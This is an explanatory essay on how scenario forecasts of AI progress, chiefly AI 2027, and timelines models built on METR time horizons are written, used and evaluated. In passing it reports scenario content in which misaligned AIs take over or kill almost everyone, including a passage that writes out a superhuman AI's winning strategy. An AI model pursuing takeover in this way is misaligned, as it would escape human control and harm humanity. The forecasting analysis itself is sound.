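# How speculative scenario forecasts of AI progress should be used and evaluated

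## What a scenario forecast is and what it can be used for

A scenario forecast of AI progress is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence might develop, which its authors offer as a plausible best guess. The best-known is AI 2027, published in April 2025 by a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. In its version of 2027, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and soon far exceed human ability. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a short slowdown gives researchers time to make the AIs safe. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

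The late 2026 section of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fair sample. A fictional company, OpenBrain, releases a model ten times cheaper than its last. The stock market has gone up 30% over the year. Junior software engineers struggle to find work because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who know how to manage teams of AIs "are making a killing". Ten thousand people march against AI in Washington, and the Department of Defense quietly starts contracting with OpenBrain. In a footnote, the authors say they have little confidence in how the Pentagon finances the deal in their scenario, but wanted to give something specific.

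A reader could use this passage in three ways. They could write down the 30% and check it at the end of the year. They could also ignore the figure and ask whether such AI would really lead to such a job market, or what a labour ministry should have ready in case it did. The passage might be good for the second and third purposes even if it is useless for the first.

### Five things that look alike

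Much of the quarrel over AI 2027 comes from readers who take it for some neighbouring kind of work. A probability forecast on one question is the simplest neighbour: a single number for a single claim, with a rule for deciding whether the claim came true. Users of the prediction market Manifold cut AI 2027 into questions of this kind. In Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* they at one point gave 62% to the story's shift in the public mood about AI, 48% to the claim about computer science degrees and 9% to China nationalising its AI research. Such numbers are easy to score, but they leave out how the events hang together. A scenario has the connections and lacks the numbers. As the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes, nobody can gracefully write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story.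 (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, though definitions differ.)

A timelines model is a quantitative model that turns assumptions about AI progress into a probability distribution over the dates when something might happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) starts from the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It extends that trend to the point where AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, and then estimates the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Data support only some of the model's settings. The AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses and does not simply adopt the model's results. With settings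 chosen by Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, the model gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation. Lifland moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he could not yet identify.

AI 2027 came with earlier models of this sort, but its story was mostly not written from their results. Lifland told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2026), in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP, that the team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts rather late, when shifting the story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones but served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. Checking the model for errors therefore cannot by itself show whether the story is right or wrong.

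A prescriptive scenario is a story of what should happen, written to test a plan. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) describes how the US and Chinese governments might put off superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, from 2030 until 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario Plan A because "it's a recommendation", though one they find plausible enough to aim for. The objection that Washington and Beijing would never strike such a deal raises a real problem for the plan, but it does not show that a forecast has failed.

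The remaining comparison is with fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, wrote an earlier scenario for a workshop where everyone had to write a short story about the future. He recalled in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that some participants described a day in the life of a character in 2035, while he wrote a timeline that began in the present and put dates on events. The result, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), goes year by year from 2022 to 2026, and he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly. Scott Alexander, a blogger and friendly judge who later co-wrote AI 2027, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

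Kokotajlo distinguishes his scenario writing from most fiction by intention, because he was trying to guess what would happen, whereas most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point. Readers cannot check a writer's intention, and Alexander redrafted AI 2027 several times to make it more gripping. But readers can check whether a text contains dates and figures that events could contradict.

### Planners who declined to predict

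Scenarios are much older than the debate about AI progress. According to SRI's *Scenario planning*, most accounts of their origin begin with Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at the RAND Corporation. Kahn considered plausibility a great virtue in a scenario, but in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* he warned analysts against stopping at the most probable case. He wrote that "history is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible."

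The oil company Shell brought the method into business. Its planners sent their first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, according to a history reproduced by Salzburg Global, and around then the company brought in Pierre Wack to win the executives' attention. One of the scenarios anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, as Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) recount in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*. Getting one of several scenarios right is less impressive than making a single forecast that comes true, but Wack's aim was to change how managers saw the world. Unless scenarios did that, he said in a line quoted by The Systems Thinker, they would be "like water on a stone". In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that planning from forecasts had worked tolerably in the stable 1950s and 1960s and then began to fail, sometimes badly. *Three Decades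 of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Romani and Van de Putte, 2005) restates his complaint that forecasts tend to go wrong ahead of major shifts, when people need them most.

Planners in this tradition write several futures and usually give them no probabilities. Assigning probabilities may lead people to consider only the most likely scenario, according to Wikipedia's article *Scenario planning*. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* applies this approach to AI policy. It offers five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can test their policies against each.

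Kokotajlo and colleagues broke with this approach in AI 2027. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they write, adding that concrete predictions make it possible to evaluate years later who was right. Even the scenario's two endings branch late from one shared story. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to risk being wrong in the ordinary sense, a risk Shell's planners hardly faced because they had not said which future they expected.

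Yet Kokotajlo also told jasmi.news that the probability of exactly this scenario is "extremely small". The two statements are compatible because any story with hundreds of details is improbable, and a best guess only has to be more likely than other stories of equal detail. Lifland told Filan that the team chose what seemed most likely on the large questions, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AIs share human goals, then filled in particulars they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals the AIs end up with.

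### Mode, median and condition

"Most likely" has a precise meaning that causes problems when applied to dates. Suppose a forecaster holds the following beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 14% | 30% |
| 2029 | 10% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 6% | 54% |
| 2032–2040 | 26%, spread evenly | 80% |
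| Later or never | 20% | |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, here 2031. A forecaster could report either year to summarize the same beliefs, and even if she reports 2027, she still thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

Forecasts of AGI tend to have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive before the forecast is made but could take decades. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for full coding automation gave a 10% chance that it happens before mid-2027, 50% before mid-2032 and 90% before 2085. The year in the title of AI 2027 was likewise its authors' mode. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031.

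The mode can also mislead about a whole story, because choosing the most likely step each time produces a calmer future than we should expect. Lifland pointed out that if each month has a 3% chance of some wild event, an author who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include one. But the chance of three years passing without any such event is about 33% (0.97^36).

The conditional probability of one thing given another is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that the second is true. If 2028 ends without AGI, the forecaster in the table must drop the 30 points of probability she gave to dates up to then and rescale the remaining 70 to total 100. Her chance for 2029 therefore rises from 10% to 10/70, or about 14%. Her median moves from 2031 to 2035, although all she has learned is that two years passed without AGI.

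Conditions can also concern what people choose to do. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives its dates on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments adopted something like Plan A and AGI came later than forecast as a result, the forecasts would not be wrong, because their condition would not have been met.

### Six uses, each with its own test

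The least demanding test of a scenario is whether it is coherent. A critic looks for contradictions, skipped steps and actors who ignore their own interests for no reason. In *Toward a Calculus of Scenarios*, Carl Builder (1983) of RAND wanted formal rules for this test, so that the defender and the critic of a military scenario could reason about its gaps together. The test can be applied before events unfold, but passing it earns a scenario only modest credit. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint in a construction bid, which is a good reason to reject the bid if it is missing but no reason to award the contract if it is included.

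A scenario can also be used to trace assumptions to their consequences. For this, its conclusions must follow from its assumptions and readers must be able to see which assumptions matter, but the assumptions need not be true. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has a model by March 2027 that codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. AI 2027 equates these copies with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but assumes that algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. It also attributes about half of past AI progress to algorithms and the other half to computing power. Averaging a fourfold speed-up in algorithms with no speed-up in computing power gives 2.5, which AI 2027 puts at roughly two. This is how many times faster overall AI progress runs because AI helps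 with the research. A reader can accept the premises and check this calculation, then change a premise. If algorithmic progress became only 1.5 times faster, the same calculation would give 1.25, and the events AI 2027 places in 2027 would no longer fit within that year.

Some readers want a scenario to give them a prior, the probability they should assign to a claim before counting a particular piece of evidence. A scenario can justify a higher prior by showing a route to an outcome where the reader saw none. But it can also raise the prior without justification, because people rate easily imagined events as more likely. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project itself warns about it. The prior therefore also needs support from outside the scenario, including the record of comparable events and the alternative paths that nobody has written up. If a forecaster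 is well calibrated, about a fifth of the claims they give a 20% probability will come true, but testing this takes many forecasts, and one scenario is far too little evidence.

Weighing evidence takes at least two hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose someone who believes in AI 2027's pace gives a 60% chance to a large anti-AI march in Washington by the end of 2026, and a sceptic, who expects plenty of anger but little progress, gives it 40%. The march would then favour the believer by only 1.5 to 1. If they give 50% and 1% to a superhuman coder by March 2027, its arrival would favour the believer by 50 to 1. A scenario therefore helps to weigh evidence to the extent that its authors commit to events their opponents think unlikely, and the opponents make commitments too. Kokotajlo recommends that two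 people each write a dated scenario, even a one-page one, and look for where the two diverge. Few people have done this. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 on its *About Us* page for a high-quality alternative scenario, and in mid-2025 Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the group's contest had drawn about 15 entries, mostly weak.

How well a scenario communicates reasoning depends on what readers take from it. Lifland hoped that a story would feel more real than an abstract argument and that more people would finish it, and the size of the audience suggests he was right. But audience size alone is a poor measure, because readers should also be able to name the main assumptions and say roughly how confident the authors were. Kokotajlo acknowledges that some readers mistook a best guess for an announcement.

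The use of scenarios closest to Kahn and Wack's is preparing decisions. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They would likewise choose AI scenarios that are plausible, consequential and not yet prepared for, and attach triggers, which are observable events, fixed in advance, that start a review or an action. One of their examples is an AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own. A scenario serves this purpose if it leads someone to a better choice, and if that choice still holds up in futures the scenario does not describe. Omitting an unlikely disaster may do much more harm than getting a date wrong by two years, but writers who aim at accuracy always have a reason to omit it. Lifland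 now thinks that AI 2027 should perhaps have contained more wild events, though each one would have given critics something else to call absurd.

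## How a scenario is written and what the writing reveals

To write *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo began with a history of 2022. He then assumed it had all happened, asked what would most plausibly come next, and continued this way to 2026. In his 2022, companies turn large language models into chatbots and excitement builds. In his 2023, money pours into start-ups whose products mostly do not work yet, and in 2024 the excitement fades because the products disappoint people. Each chapter is a forecast that assumes the earlier chapters came true, so it may differ from what he would have said about that year if asked directly in 2021.

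Kokotajlo argued that most authors start with an ending and arrange events to reach it. He worked forwards to avoid this. He and his colleagues did the same for AI 2027, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, until they reached an ending. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. After a first draft, authors know which early events the later story depends on, and they can think harder about those the second time. But they also know how the first draft ended, so the second is harder to write purely forwards.

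Writing a scenario can take anywhere from a few hours to more than half a year. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the 2021 story took him roughly two months of half-time work, while AI 2027 took five people more than half a year full-time. He has also run sessions where everyone writes a scenario in three hours. At one of them, the organisers taped the results to a wall in order, from the fastest future to the slowest.

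### What the writers hoped to learn

AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI, held the workshop where the 2021 story began. Participants wrote short future histories, or vignettes, and criticised the implausible parts of one another's. Kokotajlo's invitation, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), gave an example of a useful objection: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The writers then revised their vignettes and repeated the process. In AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the cycle continues until objections to a story's realism subside. This stopping rule depends on the critics, who won't object to a mistaken assumption they all share.

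AI Impacts mainly wanted to check whether abstract views about AI have a plausible concrete version, including the view that AI will wipe out humanity and proposals for preventing that. For example, some people think the United States must build AGI before China does. A writer who turns this view into a dated scenario has to decide what the United States would do with, say, a one-year lead. It could sabotage the Chinese project, bargain with Beijing, or enjoy faster growth until China catches up. If the writer can't find a believable continuation in which the lead matters, the view is weaker than it sounded.

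Kokotajlo also hoped for the opposite discovery, that a possibility he had dismissed makes sense at every step. Something like this happened to him in 2021. The median of his AI forecasts was then about 2029, but as he wrote more chapters, an AI takeover began to look imminent, and in his unfinished draft it happens in 2027. He published only the part up to 2026 because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. The method gave him no way to tell whether his estimate was too late or the story moved too fast. The latter is possible because always choosing the most likely next step leaves out delays as well as wild events.

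A dated story can also sharpen an argument. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that people often talk past each other when they use abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff". Readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had told him that the story he wrote in 2021 seemed about right. Yet he believed that AI as capable as the story's 2026 systems would be strong evidence of upheaval very soon. He therefore posed a much narrower question than whether takeoff will be fast, challenging readers to name an ability that AI would need for a takeover and that the story had not already shown in some weak form.

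In *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024), Lifland describes a workshop that he and others built around such disagreements. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, ending with superintelligence. In groups of three, participants then considered what median date they would give for superintelligence if another participant's scenario came true up to a certain stage. A reader might accept the third stage and still put superintelligence decades later than the author does. The two would then disagree about what the third stage implies, and arguing about whether that stage will happen would waste their time.

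Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback said the workshop was a good use of their time, though they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Romeo Dean, later a co-author of AI 2027, helped rerun it for a student group without the questions about dates, and the organisers thought leaving them out was an improvement. The participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that their forecasts got better, but their preference for the writing fits Kokotajlo's claim that authors learn from writing a scenario even if nobody reads it.

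### Chatbots on the subject of themselves

Kokotajlo's best example of such learning is the 2021 story's section on what he called "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist term. He says he thought of the topic only when he reached that point in the story.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots by 2026, and millions of times a day somebody asks one about its feelings. A chatbot that cannot explain what it is disappoints users, and one that contradicts itself embarrasses the company, so training pushes chatbots towards a consistent account of themselves. The company could train them to deny all feelings, but users find this boring and look for ways round it. Kokotajlo concluded that chatbots would end up describing their pleasures and pains and complaining that the system is rigged.

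Looking back in 2026, he called this partly right and partly wrong. Companies did start with flat denials, and some moved away from them. Anthropic, for example, wrote a constitution to shape the character of its chatbot, Claude. But Collier pointed out that Anthropic seemed to have acted from conviction, whereas in the story competition for users forces the change. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market. Writing the scenario had led him to a good question more than a year before ChatGPT existed, though his answer was only half right. A forecaster with a list of precise questions could have scored that answer only if the list included this question.

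### Games, commenters and a second ending

AI 2027 also drew on other people's ideas. When the writers reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to run tabletop exercises, war games in which players make decisions for governments and companies. About 25 of these informed the scenario. The team considered turning one game directly into the story, but instead wrote its own using ideas from several.

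An author who decides for both Washington and Beijing can easily let each side do what the plot needs. Players with opposing aims are less likely to do so. In one game, the players had their AIs build a reliable lie detector. This made a treaty possible, because the American and Chinese leaders could question each other's officials every day about cheating. The president also tested his own people's loyalty and discovered that many had been pretending, and a coup and countercoup followed. Kokotajlo says the team had not been thinking about lie detectors at all. But the game could not establish whether such a device would work. The rest of the game depended on the team's guess, which he recalled as "Yeah, I guess that's probably possible".

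The exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last one that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The project argues that governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone automates research engineering, that no company is likely to have good enough security to keep China out, and that the race appears to be tightening. After that point, governments will consider extreme moves.

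These reasons support an order of events much better than a date. All three could hold even if the superhuman coder arrived in 2031. AI 2027 warns at the end of its 2026 section that the forecast up to then is much better grounded than what follows, because the earlier part mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on in the scenario, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they depicted.

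Games that begin from this same point end very differently. Most reach superintelligence, but in some the governments let the leading company take control, in others someone invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The share of games with a given ending depends on who plays and what the organisers allow, so it is a poor guide to that ending's probability. But the variety of endings shows how much of AI 2027's second half depends on choices that other reasonable people would have made differently.

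More than 100 people commented on the draft in the largest round of feedback, in December 2024. They included congressional staffers and think-tank researchers in Washington, whom the team consulted on politics. Nobody knew who would win the 2028 presidential election, so the team picked Vance as a best guess. An earlier draft had assumed that California would pass SB 1047, a bill to regulate advanced AI. When the bill failed, the team wrote a scenario with no meaningful regulation.

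The team wrote the race ending first, by asking what would most plausibly happen next. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely lead to humans staying in control, so they knew the outcome before they began. This is close to the backwards writing that Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021.

The difference helps to explain a complaint in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. It calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. This objection is serious if the endings are two equally likely futures, but less so if the slowdown is the most likely route to a good outcome, since even that route may need a lot of luck. *AI 2040* goes further in this direction. Kokotajlo and colleagues again worked the scenario out step by step, but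 towards an outcome they recommend.

### Errors that later chapters inherit

Each period builds on the one before, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the story. The 2021 scenario held up well overall, which makes its mistakes easier to trace.

One of them concerns Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. In the story, AIs learn to play it as well as human experts in 2025, after developers place a language model inside a larger system and train the whole system through trial and error. In 2026, developers use the same technology to make AI assistants that finally work and also play video games with their users.

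Astral Codex Ten noted that AI reached this milestone in late 2022, about three years ahead of the story. Kokotajlo recalls that the program, Cicero, played well only against people who did not know they were facing an AI. It did not lead to useful assistants, though a reader who had treated Diplomacy as a sign of their arrival would have expected them within a year or so. Companies instead built them by training language models on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo now calls his version "totally wrong". He also admits that he should have done some rough sums on the video games, because processing the images an AI needs to play them is expensive and the feature would bring in little revenue.

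The assistants still arrived roughly on time. That prediction held because it depended on a broader idea, that developers would find some way, whether through Diplomacy or something else, to train language models to act and not just talk.

His forecast of AI propaganda had no such support. In the 2024 chapter, AI makes propaganda far more effective. By 2026 this has helped to divide the internet into four territories with their own censorship, and Western governments are paralysed because their politicians are products of this environment. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this", although he remains unsure how large the real effect is. Without the surge in propaganda, the divided internet lost its main cause. Readers can test any scenario the same way by removing an early event and checking which later ones still have a cause.

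The amount of time each chapter covers may also affect the pace of a scenario. AI 2027 covers 2025 and 2026 in periods of several months, then goes through 2027 month by month. If an author feels that every chapter needs a major development, chapters that cover less time will make the forecast faster. The team's separate takeoff forecast offers some protection against this, because it estimates the time between milestones without reference to the plot.

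### What the finished story leaves out

Kokotajlo found what he had written implausible at many points in the 2021 story, but he could not think of anything better and moved on. He admits this in the introduction but does not mark the places in the story. Similarly, AI 2027 narrates Vance's election victory as confidently as developments the team had studied for months, though the team had almost no confidence that he would win.

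Good prose makes such gaps harder to notice. Kokotajlo says that Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario for style and that the events remained the team's best guess. But style also affects emphasis. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that thriller material about the arms race with China overwhelms the case for safety, and suggests that the rewriting may be the cause.

AI 2027 has some defences against this. Boxes interrupt the story to explain its assumptions and mark where the authors' confidence drops. One box, in October 2027, compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote out the AI's strategy anyway, because they would have learned much less by simply declaring that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way to win.

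The boxes don't show the futures that the writers considered and rejected. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they explored many other branches, but readers see only two endings. When two expert commenters disagree about what would happen next, a writer who follows a single path has to choose between them and leave the other view out of the text.

### Starting from several futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) avoids this problem by writing several paths from the start. It listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, cut the list to nine that were as independent of each other as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on the most powerful models.

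Nine such questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers. According to CFG's account of its method, the team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten. It then revised these into five scenarios with two endings each. The team wrote them year by year, as Kokotajlo does, and similar scenarios share an opening until an event separates them. But the team knew in advance which answers each story had to reach, so it faced the same temptation as the AI 2027 team did with its slowdown ending.

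This format makes it easier to preserve disagreement among reviewers. The CFG team first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. Some of its experts thought a long standoff between rival powers was also plausible, so the team kept both as separate endings.

CFG still made many of the decisions that a single story hides in its plot, but it made them when filtering out futures. It discarded those in which the US and China race for AI supremacy without having automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not make AI such a priority without the resulting gains. Yet in AI 2027, China starts to nationalise its AI research when AI has made the leading American company's algorithmic progress only about 50% faster. If progress stalled at that point and Washington responded in kind, the result would be a future of the kind CFG excluded. CFG also left out futures with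 powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered those futures unlikely. Counting its scenarios would therefore be a misleading way to estimate the danger of such models.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a similar selection for the British Government Office for Science's first set of AI scenarios. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Checks for plausibility and coherence reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A set chosen this way may leave out likely futures because they resemble each other. Neither organisation attaches probabilities to its scenarios, so a reader who wants to know what to expect will learn less from all of them than from a single best guess.

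A fixed list of factors also limits what writers are likely to discover. CFG's original list of 25 factors included whether at least half of Americans come to see AI as conscious. The team left this out of the core nine because it seemed to matter mainly for how likely an international agreement was and what it would contain. Kokotajlo reached a related subject by imagining years of conversations between chatbots and their users, and found consequences for how companies train their models. The two approaches can inform each other. CFG took early ideas about which factors to track, such as the supply of computing power, from *What 2026 looks like*.

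## How a model turns assumptions into dates

A scenario writer can put an event in March 2027 because it seems to fit there, whereas a timelines model calculates the date from numbers that its builder has to supply. A reader who doubts the date can look for the number that led to it. The simplest such model needs three numbers and one line of arithmetic.

Two of the numbers come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed and uses the average as the task's length. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the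 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

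### Counting doublings

If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, then:

time to target = doubling time × log2(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Suppose, for illustration, that the present horizon is one hour and that AI could replace a company's coders at 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Reaching that target takes about 7.4 doublings, which would take about 52 months at seven months per doubling, or about 30 months at four.

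The doublings may also speed up. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches the target in about 38 months. This is superexponential growth. The intervals 7, 6.3, 5.67 and so on add up to no more than 70 months, however many there are, so the horizon passes every finite length in under six years.

| Illustrative assumption | Months to 167 hours (one working month) | Months to 250,000 hours (125 working years) |
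|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 7 months | 52 | 126 |
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 30 | 72 |
| The first takes 7 months, each later one 10% less | 38 | 59 |

Lifland has used a requirement about as large as the target in the last column, absurd as that target looks, according to the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Switching to this target adds more than six years if every doubling takes seven months, but less than two if each doubling is shorter than the last. The target's effect on the date therefore depends on the assumption about doubling times.

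The AI Futures Project argues that each doubling of AI's time horizon will take less time than the last, because some AI will eventually outperform humans at coding tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. The evidence is weaker than the argument. METR found that an exponential fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also finds little support so far for superexponential growth on METR's measure, but more on a measure that compares AI with the human success rate at each task length. People often fail at long tasks too, so a fixed 50% success bar can make an AI look worse than the people it might replace.

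### Which numbers to put in

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, tried this kind of extrapolation in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra explains that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her guess to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

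Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart. At seven months per doubling, starting from the low end instead of the high end makes the forecast date more than two years later.

The interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it had tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

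METR released another update in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

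The doubling time is also uncertain. METR's January update put the long-run figure at 196 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt estimated about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold per year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

One likely reason for the change is that companies greatly increased reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. They can't keep increasing it at that rate once it uses a large share of their computing power, so *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The research group Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Someone who accepts this explanation might use four months for the next few doublings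 and seven for the rest.

Other errors change the date less than their size suggests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. In the formula, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the slower pace. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, which moves the date by about two months.

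A more worrying possibility is that METR gave the longer tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would have underestimated the growth of recent horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. However, Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend that includes this easier range may therefore make progress look faster than it was.

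### The model published with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project used two methods in its April 2025 model to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that, working by itself, matches what an AI company could do if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each.

Time horizon extension is a more elaborate version of the formula above. Its inputs are the present horizon at 80% success, the doubling time, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and whether each doubling takes less time than the last. With the other inputs at their medians, the method gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028, 20 months later, for exponential growth.

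The other method, benchmarks and gaps, begins with a forecast of when AI will master a benchmark. The forecaster then lists what real work requires that the benchmark leaves out, estimates how long AI will take to close each gap, and adds those times to the benchmark date. METR's tasks, for example, leave such gaps because they are self-contained, a computer can score them, and they involve no colleagues or knowledge of an existing project. If AI mastered a benchmark in mid-2026 and then needed eight months for one gap, six for another and four for a third, the method would give the end of 2027. The method's actual median forecast was December 2028.

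This method lets readers argue about each gap separately. But the lengths are mostly guesses, and a forecaster can easily forget a gap. Evidence from inside companies suggests the total is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months at the two paces used above. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, in which case a fixed allowance would be too small.

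The model then brought the date forward to allow for AI's help with AI research. Under its assumptions, this help grows smoothly on a logarithmic scale. If AI makes no difference today and makes software research four times faster when the superhuman coder arrives, it makes research twice as fast halfway there. These earlier speed-ups greatly affect the forecast because they shorten the time left before the milestone.

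In the separate takeoff forecast, the team estimated how long human researchers would need for each step without AI, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. Suppose humans would need four years for a step, and AI speeds up their research fourfold at the start of the step and sixteenfold at the end. The step would then take between three months and a year. With the team's median settings, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

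### Two earlier models with a feedback loop

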